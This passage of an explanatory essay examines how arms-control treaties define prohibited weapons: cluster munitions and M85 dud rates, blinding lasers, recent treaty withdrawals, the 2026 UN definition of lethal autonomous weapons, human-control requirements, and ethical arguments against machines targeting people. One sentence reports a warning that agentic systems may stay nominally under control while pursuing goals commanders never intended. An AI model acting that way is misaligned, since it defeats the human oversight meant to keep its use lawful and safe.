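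Realistic trials would be slow and dangerous because someone would have to dig the duds out of the mud. The trials would also have to cover old ammunition, tired gun crews and different propellant charges. The strongest charge in the Norwegian tests produced a failure rate of 1.47 per cent, and some countries use guns that fire shells at even higher speeds. A treaty with a 1 per cent limit would have had to specify which test conditions the limit applied to.

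Governments and manufacturers had already found ways to report lower failure rates. Britain's defence ministry combined a test result of 2.3 per cent with an older one of 0.74 per cent and reported 1.9 per cent. Some sources quoted a "hazardous dud rate" of 0.06 per cent for the M85, which counted only the duds that had fully armed, although rough handling can arm the others and set them off. Human Rights Watch had observed in Iraq that British forces took less care with the weapon because they had been promised a low failure rate.

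A 1 per cent limit on failure rates might have been too high even if bomblets could meet it. Israeli media reports suggested that Israel fired about four million bomblets of all types in 2006, and 1 per cent of those would have left 40,000 duds. The limit also would not have protected people hit by cluster munitions that worked properly.

### Five features

The 2008 treaty contains no failure rate. *Notice of Re-release* (2025), from the mine clearance charity Norwegian People's Aid, says the M85 study informed the negotiations, but the charity published that study and campaigned for the ban.

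The Convention on Cluster Munitions defines a cluster munition as one that releases explosive submunitions weighing less than 20 kilograms each. It excludes munitions that release smoke or flares, air-defence weapons and a few others. It also exempts munitions that have all five of the features it lists for avoiding "indiscriminate area effects" and "the risks posed by unexploded submunitions", but the M85 submunition has none of these features.

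| Feature | Required for the exemption | M85 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of submunitions | Fewer than ten | 49 in a shell |
| Weight of each | More than 4 kilograms | 292 grams |
| Targeting | Detects and engages a single object | Explodes where it lands |
| Self-destruction | Electronic | Slow-burning charge |
| Self-deactivation | Electronic | None |

An inspector can check most of these conditions with a technical drawing and a set of scales. On a literal reading, the rule mentions effects to explain what the required features are for, and the inspector does not have to measure those effects. A 300-gram bomblet that never failed would still be unlawful, which makes the rule over-inclusive in principle, but nobody has shown that such a bomblet exists. The Government of Canada's *Prohibiting Cluster Munitions Act* (2014) copied the same conditions into criminal law.

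The list could also be under-inclusive, because a weapon might have all five features and still fail often. King and colleagues note that it would cost too much to fire enough of these advanced weapons to establish a reliable failure rate. The limit on the number of submunitions makes this less dangerous, since an exempt weapon would leave at most nine duds even if every submunition failed. The treaty therefore depends less on predicting the failure rate. Norwegian People's Aid gives an example without such a limit. If 10 per cent of warheads or bomblets failed, 500 missiles with a single warhead would leave 50 duds, while 500 carrying 950 bomblets each would leave 47,500.

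The targeting condition in the Convention on Cluster Munitions makes it hard to regulate all weapons by a single principle. To be exempt from the ban, a submunition must find its own target, typically a vehicle, after a soldier has fired it. The negotiators treated this ability as a safety feature because the alternative was a weapon that hit everything in the area. Norwegian People's Aid still recommends sensor-fuzed weapons as a replacement for cluster munitions, though a strict rule against letting machines select targets might forbid them.

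### The purpose of a laser

The *Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995) is the treaty most closely tied to the harm itself. It forbids states to use or transfer laser weapons "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness, whether as their only combat function or as one of several, but doesn't explicitly forbid making or storing them.

The United Nations' *Additional Protocol to the Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use* (1995) defines permanent blindness as an irreversible and seriously disabling loss of sight, equivalent to less than 20/200 vision with both eyes. Someone with 20/200 vision has to stand 20 feet from an eye chart to read what most people can read from 200 feet. An inspector does not need to examine victims, however, because the question is whether the weapon's designers meant it to cause such blindness.

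A ban on every laser capable of blinding someone would have covered much ordinary equipment. Armies use lasers to measure distances and guide bombs, and looking directly into even a low-power beam can destroy the part of the retina that sees fine detail, as the Federation of American Scientists notes. In January 1995 the United States opposed any protocol, arguing that the difficulties for legitimate lasers would outweigh the humanitarian benefits. The ban that states adopted nine months later still allowed lasers for attacking optical equipment, according to Laser Focus World's *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons*, and this narrow wording probably helped them reach agreement.

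The ban on blinding lasers still allows an army to use a laser that dazzles people temporarily, or one that destroys the sensors on a tank. It protects only "unenhanced vision", meaning the naked eye or an eye with glasses or contact lenses, so it does not cover a laser built to blind soldiers through their binoculars. Article 3 also excludes blindness that is an incidental effect of a legitimate use of lasers. A separate article requires armies to take feasible precautions against blinding people, including training their troops. This covers some careless use of lawful lasers, but deciding what is "feasible" requires the kind of judgement that the ban avoids.

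A weapon's purpose is also harder to inspect than a pressure plate or the number of bomblets. An inspector can get clues from a laser's power and wavelength, but a manufacturer can describe a laser that blinds people as an anti-sensor weapon. Because the ban covers lasers designed to blind as "one of their combat functions", adding a second, innocent purpose does not make the weapon lawful. The inspector still has to prove the first purpose, probably from design documents that the manufacturer controls.

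### Leaving the treaties

Lithuania left the cluster munitions treaty on 6 March 2025. The ICRC called the exit unprecedented because no state had previously withdrawn from a global humanitarian treaty. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the Mine Ban Treaty in December 2025, followed by Finland in January 2026 and Poland in February. Global Rift reports that the Mine Ban Treaty has 162 remaining members. The cluster munitions treaty had 112 members after Vanuatu joined in March 2026.

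The departing governments mainly cited security. Estonia said it was withdrawing "due to the deteriorated security situation", according to the United Nations' notification *Estonia* (2025). In the *Statement by the Estonian, Latvian, Lithuanian and Polish Ministers of Defence*, published by Poland's defence ministry, the ministers wanted "flexibility and freedom of choice" for their forces on the border with Russia and Belarus. Lithuania's defence minister defended leaving the cluster munitions treaty by arguing that such conventions matter when all countries follow them, and that Russia does not, according to Defence Blog's *Lithuania exits cluster munitions convention amid geopolitical tensions*.

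The Mine Ban Treaty does not let a state complete a withdrawal while it is at war, so Ukraine announced in July 2025 that it was suspending the treaty instead. Abramson (2026) reports in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* that the other parties rejected the suspension because the treaty has no provision for it.

The governments wanted to be free to use the mines that the victim-activation criterion correctly identifies, and none of their arguments was a complaint about the definitions. An outcome criterion that banned the same mines would have come under the same pressure. Part of the motive may have been to send a signal. Lithuania's Ministry of National Defence described the recommendation to leave the mine treaty as a "strategic message", and according to an analysis on ReliefWeb, the withdrawals are likewise more about showing resolve than about adding a new defence option.

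The landmine ban covers mines that their victims set off, but this same feature lets a small army guard a border without soldiers watching every metre. A government will find such a rule hardest to keep when it fears invasion.

Lithuania did give one reason that concerns the criterion itself. In its notice of withdrawal from the cluster munitions treaty, it cited "enhanced safety mechanisms and self-destruct mechanisms" that now "minimize humanitarian concerns". If that were true, the list of five features would forbid weapons that no longer cause the harm it was meant to prevent. Norwegian People's Aid replies that no cluster munition on the market or in development meaningfully changes the findings on the M85. The organization is not neutral, but Lithuania would need combat evidence to make its case, because the M85 came with much the same promise and performed about ten times worse than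 promised in Lebanon.

The United States, which never joined the Mine Ban Treaty, has moved towards a similar position on mines. According to Abramson, a memo from Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth in December 2025 lifted geographic limits on their use and let commanders decide where to lay "non-persistent" mines, which stop working after a set time. The treaty bans these too, because its definition does not depend on how long a mine lasts. A timer may protect people who cross the field years later, but while the mine is active, a civilian can still set it off as easily as a soldier can.

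The older rule against unnecessary suffering has not led states to withdraw in this way. A government that wants mines can argue military need under that rule. Finland could not keep a stock of anti-personnel mines and claim to comply with the Mine Ban Treaty, so it had to withdraw publicly and give six months' notice.

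## The United Nations definition of a lethal autonomous weapon

Governments that wanted rules for autonomous weapons had to define them by what they can do, because these weapons need not have a distinctive part like the trigger by which inspectors can recognise an anti-personnel mine. The Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) worked on a definition for three years and adopted one by consensus on 4 September 2026. Delegates disagreed about which decisions a machine has to make to count as a lethal autonomous weapon. They also disagreed, into the last week, about whether it has to be able to kill.

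The definition is in paragraph 25 of the group's final report. The international lawyer Aurel Sari analyses it in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026). The definition covers "a combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together" that meets two criteria. The combination must be "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" without intervention by a human operator, which is an authority criterion, and it must be able to engage the target "in a way that results in loss of life", which is an outcome criterion. Nine months earlier, the main sentence of the draft contained only the authority criterion.

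States call the paragraph a "working characterization" because it only determines which weapons the rest of the report covers. It bans nothing, and France pointed out that international humanitarian law still applies to any weapon the paragraph leaves out. The wording matters because the report's later safeguards are for weapons that fit the characterization.

### Identifying, selecting and engaging

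In March 2025, the ICRC explained how it uses three terms, according to the United Nations' *2nd Meeting* (2025), an automatic transcript. *Identifying* means drawing up a general profile of the target, such as a particular type of tank, or a list of possible targets. *Selecting* means matching one object or person against that profile. If a commander sends a drone into a valley to destroy tanks, for example, the drone might select the tank beside the bridge. *Engaging* means using force against the selected object or person. The ICRC was mainly concerned about weapons that strike a person or object that no human has selected.

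Israel used the terms "identify", "select" and "engage" differently. It gave the example of a homing missile that soldiers launch towards a specific target, which the missile then finds by its signal. In Israel's view, the missile identifies and engages the target but does not select it. Armies have had such missiles for decades, so Israel wanted the definition to require all three functions. The ICRC worried that this would exclude a drone whenever a human had drawn up the target profile, because the human would then have done the identifying.

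The 18 December draft of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) contained the resulting compromise. It required all three functions but added that a weapon still counts if a human operator "sets the parameters of the target(s)". Norway later said the stricter list was a big concession that it could accept because of the added sentence.

A definition based on functions does not depend on a weapon's technology. Chile noted that it also covers systems without AI, and Bulgaria expected it to remain valid as technology changes. Swapping a sensor, as the maker of the camera gun did, would not change whether a weapon meets the definition.

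Many governments also wanted to keep familiar "fire-and-forget" missiles out of the definition. The draft of June 2026 therefore excluded a weapon when the people planning or carrying out an attack determine its "specific target or group of targets". Pakistan was concerned about the phrase "group of targets". If "all tanks in this district" counts as a group, the exclusion would cover munitions that search a wide area for hours and select their own targets, which were the weapons that had prompted the talks. According to a United Nations transcript, the group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, stated a narrower meaning a few hours before the group adopted the report. The exclusion applies only if the attackers determined the group themselves, for example by picking out a particular formation. If they choose only a category and the machine selects which of its members to strike,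 the weapon still falls under the definition.

Brazil raised the harder case of a munition that soldiers direct at one specific target but that may circle for days before it strikes. By then the target may be beside a school bus. Brazil wanted the exclusion to apply only if the attackers had also chosen the time and circumstances of the strike. The chair offered "the moment of engagement", but Singapore replied that nobody firing an ordinary torpedo knows exactly when it will hit. Britain preferred "circumstances", the United States preferred "timing of the attack", and Türkiye opposed any addition because it would bring more weapons under the definition. The chair recorded understandings on the final day, but the only one about this exclusion concerned the group of targets, not the timing.

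### Why some states wanted the word "lethal"

The December draft used "lethal" only as part of the weapon's name and did not define it. Under a sentence in the draft, later known as 25B, a lethal autonomous weapon is not excluded from the definition just because someone can also use it without killing anyone, for example to wound people or wreck equipment.

Several military powers wanted the definition to put more emphasis on death. At the opening of the final session on 31 August 2026, Russia proposed adding the words "causing death to a person", according to that morning's transcript (United Nations, 2026). Russia argued that without them the definition would cover attacks that only damaged infrastructure, which would exceed the group's mandate to discuss *lethal* weapons. The United States, India and Israel suggested "with lethal force". China wanted to require that the weapon be designed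 to kill people. Israel had argued in 2025 that dropping lethality would draw the group into matters outside its mandate and expertise, such as law enforcement.

Israel's point about police is weak, because the draft already applied only within the scope of the CCW, a treaty on armed conflict. The argument from the mandate is procedurally stronger, but it gives no reason to treat a machine that decides to kill differently from one that decides to maim.

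Opponents of the change argued that protection under IHL does not depend on lethality, since IHL protects civilians from injury as well as death and also protects civilian objects. The ICRC added that a weapon that cannot kill can still cause unnecessary suffering, which the SIrUS Project had tried to measure. Panama's delegate asked what would follow if a civilian survived an autonomous weapon's attack but lost a limb.

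Norway objected on practical grounds to counting a weapon only when someone dies, because nobody could then classify it until after it had fired. States could not review such a weapon before buying it, and the same drone might meet the definition in one use and not in another. Norway was willing to define "lethal" by a weapon's capacity to kill, but not by whether it had killed. It also preferred a definition that was too broad to one that was too narrow, because it thought states could narrow the scope later more easily than they could extend it.

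The two sides had also been reading 25B differently. South Korea took it to mean that a weapon able to kill still falls under the definition when it only wounds. Nigeria and several others thought 25B helped to bring in weapons that only wound or destroy, and that the term "lethal force" was inconsistent with it. The wording of 25B supports South Korea's reading, because it concerns how people use a weapon that is already lethal. But the ambiguity had allowed both sides to accept the text.

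### The last week

On the afternoon of 31 August the chair added "with lethal force" to the main sentence. He told delegates bluntly that he needed the phrase to get consensus and asked only whether they could live with it, according to the United Nations (2026) transcript. (The transcript is not an official record, and in places the software turned "lethal force" into "little force".)

Many states could not agree, or could not agree yet. Austria, Cuba, Ireland, Peru and the United Arab Emirates saw an actual or potential conflict with 25B. Others objected that international humanitarian law does not define lethal force. The chair borrowed a definition from criminal law that would have covered much more than killing. It defined lethal force as physical force that a reasonable person would consider likely to cause death or serious bodily injury.

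Russia then offered to replace "lethal force" with "lethal consequences". The chair resisted because the phrase described a result, which users learn only after they fire. Pakistan also said it would find it difficult to support wording about consequences. China proposed limiting the definition to systems "designed primarily to cause death to persons", to exclude a device for lighting or marking a battlefield that hit someone by accident. The chair answered with an example of why a designer's purpose is a poor guide to how an army will use a weapon: the 88-millimetre anti-aircraft gun, which soldiers discovered was extremely effective against tanks.

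Switzerland suggested dropping "lethal" and writing "with force", and the United States said it was open to this. The next morning Norway, Canada, Belgium and Denmark also supported or preferred it, while Japan and Greece backed "lethal force" (United Nations, 2026, transcript of 1 September). Germany could accept "lethal force" if 25B stayed as it was. Belgium warned that "lethal force" might exclude cyber weapons and "less than lethal" weapons.

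By Friday the group had adopted neither Russia's "lethal consequences" nor the Swiss compromise. Its wording, "in a way that results in loss of life", was closer to Russia's and described a result, which the chair had tried to avoid on Monday. This was workable only because the words "is capable of" came earlier in the sentence. The chair recorded that those words apply to everything after them, including the manner of engagement, and that neither a weapon's intended purpose nor its primary function matters.

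The qualifying sentence also survived. Hours before the adoption, the chair confirmed that states must read 25B and the main sentence together, so any use of a weapon with the required capability falls under the definition, whatever effect that use has. Russia and its allies on this point had added a reference to death to the main sentence, but their opponents had ensured that a weapon's use can meet the definition without killing anyone.

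### Four weapons under the new wording

The effect of the change is easiest to see in particular weapons. Each example below is assumed to include something states accept as a weapon, and to identify, select and engage targets without a human operator. The middle column uses the chair's criminal-law meaning of lethal force and restores the word "can", as Britain and others wanted.

| What the weapon does | December 2025 draft | "With lethal force" | Adopted text |
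|---|---|---|---|
| Destroys an empty radar | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Wounds people but rarely kills | Covered | Covered if the wounds are serious | Covered, because it can kill |
| Cuts a hospital's power | Covered | Probably not covered | Arguably covered |
| Kills only when someone misuses it | Covered | Covered | Covered |

The radar drone carries enough explosive to wreck a radar, so it could also kill an operator sitting beside it. Under 25B, it does not matter that nobody is there on the day of the attack. Most weapons that can destroy a vehicle or a building could also kill someone nearby, so the loss-of-life test excludes almost no weapons that use ordinary explosives.

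The second weapon might be a drone that fires rubber bullets at people's legs. Unlike the SIrUS criteria, the adopted text sets no minimum death rate, so on a literal reading, one death in ten thousand is enough to show that the drone is capable of killing. A state that wanted to exclude the drone could argue that a "capable" weapon must kill more often than by freak accident, but the text gives little basis for deciding how much more often.

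A weapon that cannot kill is probably outside the definition. An autonomous drone with a laser that blinds soldiers would violate the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers, but it would not be a lethal autonomous weapon under paragraph 25 unless it could also cause death. The sentence in 25B would not bring the drone within the definition, because it applies to non-lethal uses of a system that can kill. On Monday the chair had told Senegal that 25B would bring in systems that cause injury or damage, which sounded broader, but Friday's statement is the better guide because it is clearer and came just before the adoption.

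Suppose malicious software chooses a power station by itself and shuts it down, and patients on ventilators die. The software uses no physical force against them, so the phrase "with lethal force" would probably have excluded it. The adopted wording that replaced this phrase may be broader, because the shutdown did result in loss of life and the wording does not require the death to be direct. A government could still plausibly object that software is not a weapon, or that the software engaged the power station and not the patients.

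The last case, which is close to China's example, is an armed drone that fires flares to mark enemy vehicles for aircraft and kills only if someone directs it to fire them into a crowd. China's wording would have excluded this drone and the other three cases, because no one designed any of them primarily to kill people. The adopted text includes the drone if its flares count as weapons. That makes the definition broad, but a manufacturer cannot avoid it by claiming a harmless purpose, as the maker of a blinding laser might try to do. India had favoured "designed to" and acknowledged that "primarily designed to", the wording of an older CCW protocol, had caused disputes.

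### What "capable of" includes

Sari argues that the reference to capability also widens the definition by affecting which machines count as parts of a weapon. Earlier drafts required "functionally integrated" components. Under that wording, a military weather station that sends data to a missile battery would not be part of the weapon, since the battery can fire without it. Several states found the term unclear, and the chair replaced it with "operating together", which he thought meant the same thing.

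Sari doubts that it does. In a modern network, one sensor may spot a possible target, software elsewhere may confirm it, and whichever weapon is nearest may attack it. Different machines may take these roles an hour later. The parts of the weapon can therefore change during a battle, and it may be impossible to list them in advance. Sari argues that the definition, read literally, might include a sensor merely because it could contribute to an attack. States might then have to review the sensor as a weapon under Article 36, though nobody had thought of it as one. Sari finds it unclear whether the group intended this.

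The wording allows a narrower reading, in which the combination as a whole must be able to identify, select and engage a target, so a sensor that cannot do all three does not qualify by itself. The sensor could still be part of a combination that does qualify, and the text does not make clear where that combination ends. Australia said the group did not intend to cover software that only supplies information to such a weapon. India was worried about components with mostly peaceful uses and asked for a further paragraph to protect civilian research.

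The word "capable" also changes the authority criterion. If the depot's self-firing gun and button gun were one product with a switch, a rule about permission would forbid only the self-firing setting. Paragraph 25 appears to cover both settings, because the product can fire without a human even when the army requires someone to press the button. This makes the test closer to a design criterion, which an inspector could apply before the army deploys the gun. But if a manufacturer can add the self-firing mode with a software update, the inspector's finding may soon be out of date.

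The exclusion for targets that humans have chosen depends on how a weapon is used. A drone falls outside the definition when an officer sends it after one particular convoy, but the same drone meets the definition when the officer sends it to hunt for tanks. An inspector would therefore have to know about the attack as well as the machine, and the chair's statement that only capability matters oversimplifies the paragraph. States reviewing a new drone could reasonably disagree about whether it is a lethal autonomous weapon if its users can choose each target themselves.

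### Control and human judgement

The rest of the text, on what states may do with these weapons, relies more on the outcome criterion than the definition does. The December draft prohibited autonomous weapons that are inherently indiscriminate, that cause unnecessary suffering or that armies cannot lawfully use for other reasons. It also prohibited using any autonomous weapon whose effects the attacker cannot anticipate and limit as IHL requires. No clause prohibited a machine from choosing whom to kill. The camera gun at the depot would fit the definition, but an army that could predict and limit the harm could use it.

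The authority side consisted of a general requirement and a list of measures. "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" was necessary, according to the draft, to ensure that the weapons' use and effects complied with international law. States should:

- keep the weapons under a responsible chain of command, with a human assessing the legal obligations;
- limit the types of targets, the duration and area of an operation, and the number of attacks a weapon can make autonomously;
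- prevent a weapon from significantly changing its mission parameters without human intervention, including through machine learning during use;
- make sure that people can deactivate the weapon in time, or that it can disable or destroy itself;
- confine it to a defined perimeter and to military objects.

The draft's reason for requiring human judgement and control was instrumental. They help ensure that armies obey the law, so the reason would weaken if a machine complied more reliably than its operators. Ukraine drew roughly this conclusion in August when it called judgement and control "not absolute" and said that they serve compliance, including the protection of civilians. The Holy See gave an intrinsic reason, quoting Pope Leo XIV's view that moral judgement involves conscience and cannot be reduced to calculation, and asked for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. The draft's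 closest equivalent to this reason was a reference to "due regard for ethical considerations".

States also disagreed about what the word "human" should modify. By the final session the draft contained the phrase "control and human judgment". Britain preferred this order because, it said, humans exercise judgement, while states apply control measures to their systems. A timer or a geographic limit in the software can provide "control", whereas "human control" suggests that a person is operating the weapon. The newer phrase is also easier to reconcile with the Pentagon's policy, which since 2012 has called for appropriate human judgement over the use of force. Brazil, speaking for some forty states, continued to describe "human judgment and control" as central to the text.

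The wording reflected a disagreement about when a human must be involved. Cameroon argued that designing and programming a weapon does not give people meaningful control at the moment it uses force. Bangladesh wanted humans to determine the specific targets. Türkiye thought that control could be indirect, and objected that recent drafts had dropped a sentence explaining that human control does not mean constant, direct control. If an officer sets a drone's search area and time limit in the morning and then stops supervising it, that may be enough control on Türkiye's reading but probably not on Cameroon's.

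Türkiye also complained that "should" had become "must" in several paragraphs. On the last day it joined the consensus but put its own interpretation on record. It said that "must" reflected only duties each state already had, and that the references to control and judgement created no new legal standard and did not require constant human control at every phase. On Monday it had asked for the report itself to include the point about constant control. Since Türkiye was now making that point in its own statement, the missing sentence had probably not been restored. The rule about mission parameters survived in some form, since Türkiye said it read the relevant paragraph as allowing autonomous functions, including those for self-protection and navigation, within parameters that a human had authorised beforehand.

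Even a clear requirement for approval can fail if the person approving does not understand the machine. INHR, an organisation that runs expert discussions on military AI, warned the session about agentic systems, which can plan and act over time. Such a system might remain nominally under human control while it pursues a goal in ways its commander never intended. The December draft addressed part of this problem with duties for states to train operators, provide understandable interfaces and reduce *automation bias*, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. These duties are the part of the text most likely to give real authority to someone like the guard at the depot, who presses the button at every alarm.

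### Two more years of drafting

Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted over 70 states, 66 of them parties to the CCW, that were ready to negotiate a treaty based on the text. In a working paper that August, the ICRC (2026) called the definition "workable and principled" and urged states not to weaken it or narrow its scope. Russia and the United States argued that existing law was enough, according to a Reuters story carried by bdnews24 (2026). Türkiye, too, had joined the September consensus while insisting that the group's work should not become a step towards a binding instrument.

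Russia blocked the agenda when the CCW's Review Conference opened on 16 November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama pressed for states to negotiate a binding treaty within one year, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which summarises Guardian reporting. The talks continued through the last night and ended just before five on Saturday morning.

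In the final dispute, Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" (Løvold, 2026, *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*), so delegates agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" instead. The conference gave the GGE until 2028 to recommend whether the instrument should be legally binding (日本時事新聞, 2026, *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く*). Because the group works by consensus, any single state that opposed a treaty in November can block that recommendation. Paragraph 25 also leaves states free to revise the definition.

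## The proposed ban on machines that target people

The draft that governments took into their final negotiating session in August 2026 defined lethal autonomous weapons but did not ban machines from choosing people as targets. The ICRC asked governments to add that ban. Its proposal regulates almost entirely by the decisions a machine may make, because it would apply to accurate machines as well as inaccurate ones. But the ICRC defends it mainly with predictions about harm. Philosophers who object to such machines on other grounds disagree about what is wrong with them.

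### Two additions to the text

The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposed two new clauses. The first would prohibit states "in all circumstances" from developing and using lethal autonomous weapons that are designed or used to target people. A weapon could meet that description in two ways:

- It is "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons". This adapts the wording of the Mine Ban Treaty and covers a gun that fires when it senses body heat.
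- Its target profile, the description that it matches against its sensor readings, "otherwise represents one or more persons". A profile of a human figure with a rifle would fall under the ban.

Because the clause covers use as well as design, an army would violate it by loading a human profile into an anti-tank drone, whatever the manufacturer intended. At the depot, the clause would forbid the self-firing gun and the more accurate camera gun but allow the button gun. It would also allow the net thrower if the nets cannot kill anyone, since the clause covers only *lethal* autonomous weapons.

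The clause has other gaps. It mentions developing and using these weapons but not stockpiling or selling them, whereas the Mine Ban Treaty also forbids stockpiling and selling mines. It would not cover a drone that soldiers send after one particular person, because the GGE's definition leaves such weapons out. Because a tank's profile represents an object rather than a person, a drone could still find a tank by itself and kill the crew.

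The second clause would restrict lethal autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature". Under IHL, an object can be a lawful target because of its nature, location, purpose or use. Tanks, military radars and warships are military by nature. A hotel becomes a military objective by use while troops are staying in it, and a bridge may become one by purpose when enemy forces are about to cross it. The ICRC is concerned that these other objects can lose their military role after a weapon is launched but before it strikes. For example, a drone launched against buses carrying soldiers might strike one that has gone back to carrying civilians.

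This limit had appeared in earlier drafts but was missing from the August text. The first clause is still needed because the limit applies only to use, so under the limit alone a state could still develop a weapon that targets people. The limit does seem to cover the use of such weapons, since a person is not an object. In its briefing *CCW GGE LAWS 26 November 2024 draft of the 'rolling text'*, Article 36, an organisation that works on weapons law, read an earlier version as an attempt to deal with weapons that target people.

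According to Al-Monitor (2026), Gisel, speaking for the ICRC, said that bans were essential for only two categories of autonomous weapons: those that target people and those whose effects their operators cannot adequately predict. In its paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, published in December 2025, the ICRC observes that armies typically use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, mostly where there are no civilians and almost always with a person supervising. If so, the ban would deprive armies of little that they already have. They have not accepted it, and on 3 December 2026 *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), on the ICRC Humanitarian Law & Policy Blog, was still calling for states to revisit the idea.

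### Reasons that depend on harm

The working paper gives mostly instrumental reasons for the ban. The main one is that a machine may attack people whom the law protects, including soldiers who are wounded or trying to surrender. Such people can be hard to recognise. In the ICRC's example, a soldier bending to put down a rifle may look to a sensor much like one about to shoulder it. France and Belgium treat a white flag as surrender, but Canada and the United States treat it as a request to talk. A wounded soldier may lie still, gesture incoherently or move towards the enemy to get medical care. An army that sent out a swarm of drones unable to recognise surrender or injury might leave no survivors, which could violate the rule against denying quarter.

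These examples show that the task is difficult, but not that soldiers do it better than machines. The ICRC acknowledges that such judgements are already complex for humans, and it gives no error rates for soldiers or machines. It also argues that these judgements cannot be reduced to numerical values in a target profile. This objection applies well to a heat sensor, but less well to recognition software that learns from thousands of examples. However, the ICRC also wants to ban weapons whose behaviour users cannot understand and predict, and it gives machine learning as a likely example. A program flexible enough to recognise surrender may be too opaque to be permitted under that second ban.

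The working paper also warns that weapons built for war could spread to police forces, which under human rights law may use force only when absolutely necessary and as a last resort. Armed groups and criminals might get them too. Article 36 adds that bias in a system's design could put some groups of people at greater risk. Effective controls on who has the weapons would address the worry about proliferation, though better performance on the battlefield would not, so this reason is still instrumental. The risk of proliferation also helps explain why the ICRC wants to forbid developing the weapons as well as using them.

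One of the ICRC's legal arguments is harder to classify. IHL requires the people who launch an attack to judge whether it is lawful. But the user of an autonomous weapon does not know who will trigger it, or exactly when and where, so the user has to judge every possible strike in advance. This would remain a problem even if the machine made fewer mistakes than soldiers do. But if the human judgement is only a means of preventing unlawful killing, the argument is instrumental, like the one in the GGE's draft.

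The ICRC also has an intrinsic objection. It earlier told a CCW review conference that autonomous weapons "fundamentally" raise ethical concerns about replacing human decisions on life and death with sensors and software. Its 2018 ethics report named three concerns: the loss of human agency, the diffusion of moral responsibility and the loss of dignity. The December 2025 paper excludes ethics from its scope, and the working paper barely develops the objection. This is probably tactical, since all CCW members have accepted that IHL applies to these weapons but do not share a theory of dignity.

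### Who answers for a wrongful death

The philosopher Robert Sparrow made the best-known argument about responsibility in *Killer Robots* (2007). Sparrow imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have made clear that they want to surrender, and asks who has committed the war crime. The argument goes roughly as follows:

1. An army can fight justly only if someone can fairly be held responsible for the deaths it causes.
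2. The designers are not responsible if they warned the army about the machine's limits, because an autonomous machine may make choices that they neither intended nor could predict.
3. The commander is not responsible either, because the commander did not control the machine's choice.
4. The machine cannot be responsible, because nobody can punish something that cannot suffer.
5. Nobody is therefore responsible, and it is wrong to use the machine.

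Sparrow bases the starting premise on respect for the enemy. He thinks an army treats people as vermin if it kills them in a way that leaves nobody responsible for their deaths.

The claim about the commander is the easiest to dispute. A commander who releases a weapon without knowing what it will do has already made a blameworthy choice, much like someone who lets a tiger loose in a village. The ICRC reads the law similarly, holding that a human always decides to launch the weapon and remains accountable for its strikes. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, replies that international criminal law requires intent tied to a specific attack, so a court is unlikely to convict a commander whose drone kills someone unforeseeably. If the enemy is jamming the drone's signals, investigators may not be able to establish what it detected. These serious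 enforcement problems don't show that nobody could fairly be held responsible, and lawmakers could reduce them by making states and manufacturers liable, as Castellanos-Jankiewicz proposes.

In *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2016), Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller reject the opening premise. They argue that the important question is whether a weapon distributes risk fairly, and that some autonomous weapons could do so. People already accept similar gaps in responsibility elsewhere. If a properly built and inspected bridge collapses in a freak storm, there may be nobody to blame, and few would conclude that building it was wrong. Soldiers also make honest, reasonable mistakes for which nobody deserves punishment.

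Sparrow's reason is intrinsic in the sense that it does not depend on the number of deaths, but a good liability rule might remove it. It also fits the ICRC's ban poorly, because it applies to targeting a tank crew as much as a soldier on foot, and it is a weak objection to a crude heat-sensing gun, whose behaviour its owner can predict.

### The decision to kill

Peter Asaro, a philosopher of technology, objects to letting a machine decide to kill, however accurate it is. *On Banning Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Asaro, 2012) starts from the idea that nobody may take a life arbitrarily. Asaro argues that a killing is arbitrary unless someone has considered the particular situation and judged that the killing is justified. A machine can match data to a pattern, but it does not understand what a human life is or why taking one needs a justification. Asaro concludes that an army cannot legitimately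 delegate this decision to a machine. He compares this to a trial, where the defendant has a right to a human judge, even if a program could predict guilt more accurately.

Christof Heyns, then the United Nations investigator on unlawful killings, took a similar position in a 2013 report to the Human Rights Council. He wrote that machines have neither morality nor mortality and should not hold the power of life and death over people. In later essays he focused on the target, arguing that a person facing a machine is only an object that fits a description and has nobody to appeal to, when they could at least hope for mercy from a human enemy.

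Asaro's argument is about the person who should be deciding, and it would apply even if the target never knew what had fired. Heyns's argument about mercy is more vulnerable, because modern soldiers often kill people who have no chance to appeal to them. Someone shot by a sniper a kilometre away usually dies without knowing that anyone was there. Human involvement also does not guarantee respect, since some soldiers kill out of hatred, which a machine cannot do.

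Heyns can answer that snipers sometimes decide not to shoot even when the shot would be lawful, whereas a machine that follows the law perfectly would kill every lawful target it was sent to kill. But if this mercy saves many people, the lives saved are also an outcome that someone could count. The only purely intrinsic part left of the dignity argument is the claim that people have a right to a human decision even when it does not change what happens to them.

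### Acting for the right reasons

Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser give two arguments in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* (2015). One is that moral judgement cannot be written down as a list of rules, so a robot cannot replicate it. This argument resembles the ICRC's point about target profiles, and it would lose its force if machines made equally good decisions another way.

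The philosophers' other argument applies even if a machine's decisions are as good as a human's, or better. They imagine a racist who longs to murder members of a certain ethnic group. When the racist's country enters a just war against an enemy from that group, the racist enlists and kills only lawful targets. Most people would find something wrong with this soldier even though every shot was permissible, and would rather send someone who fought for good reasons. A machine does not act for moral reasons at all, so a killing by a machine is worse in one respect than the same killing by a soldier with the right motives.

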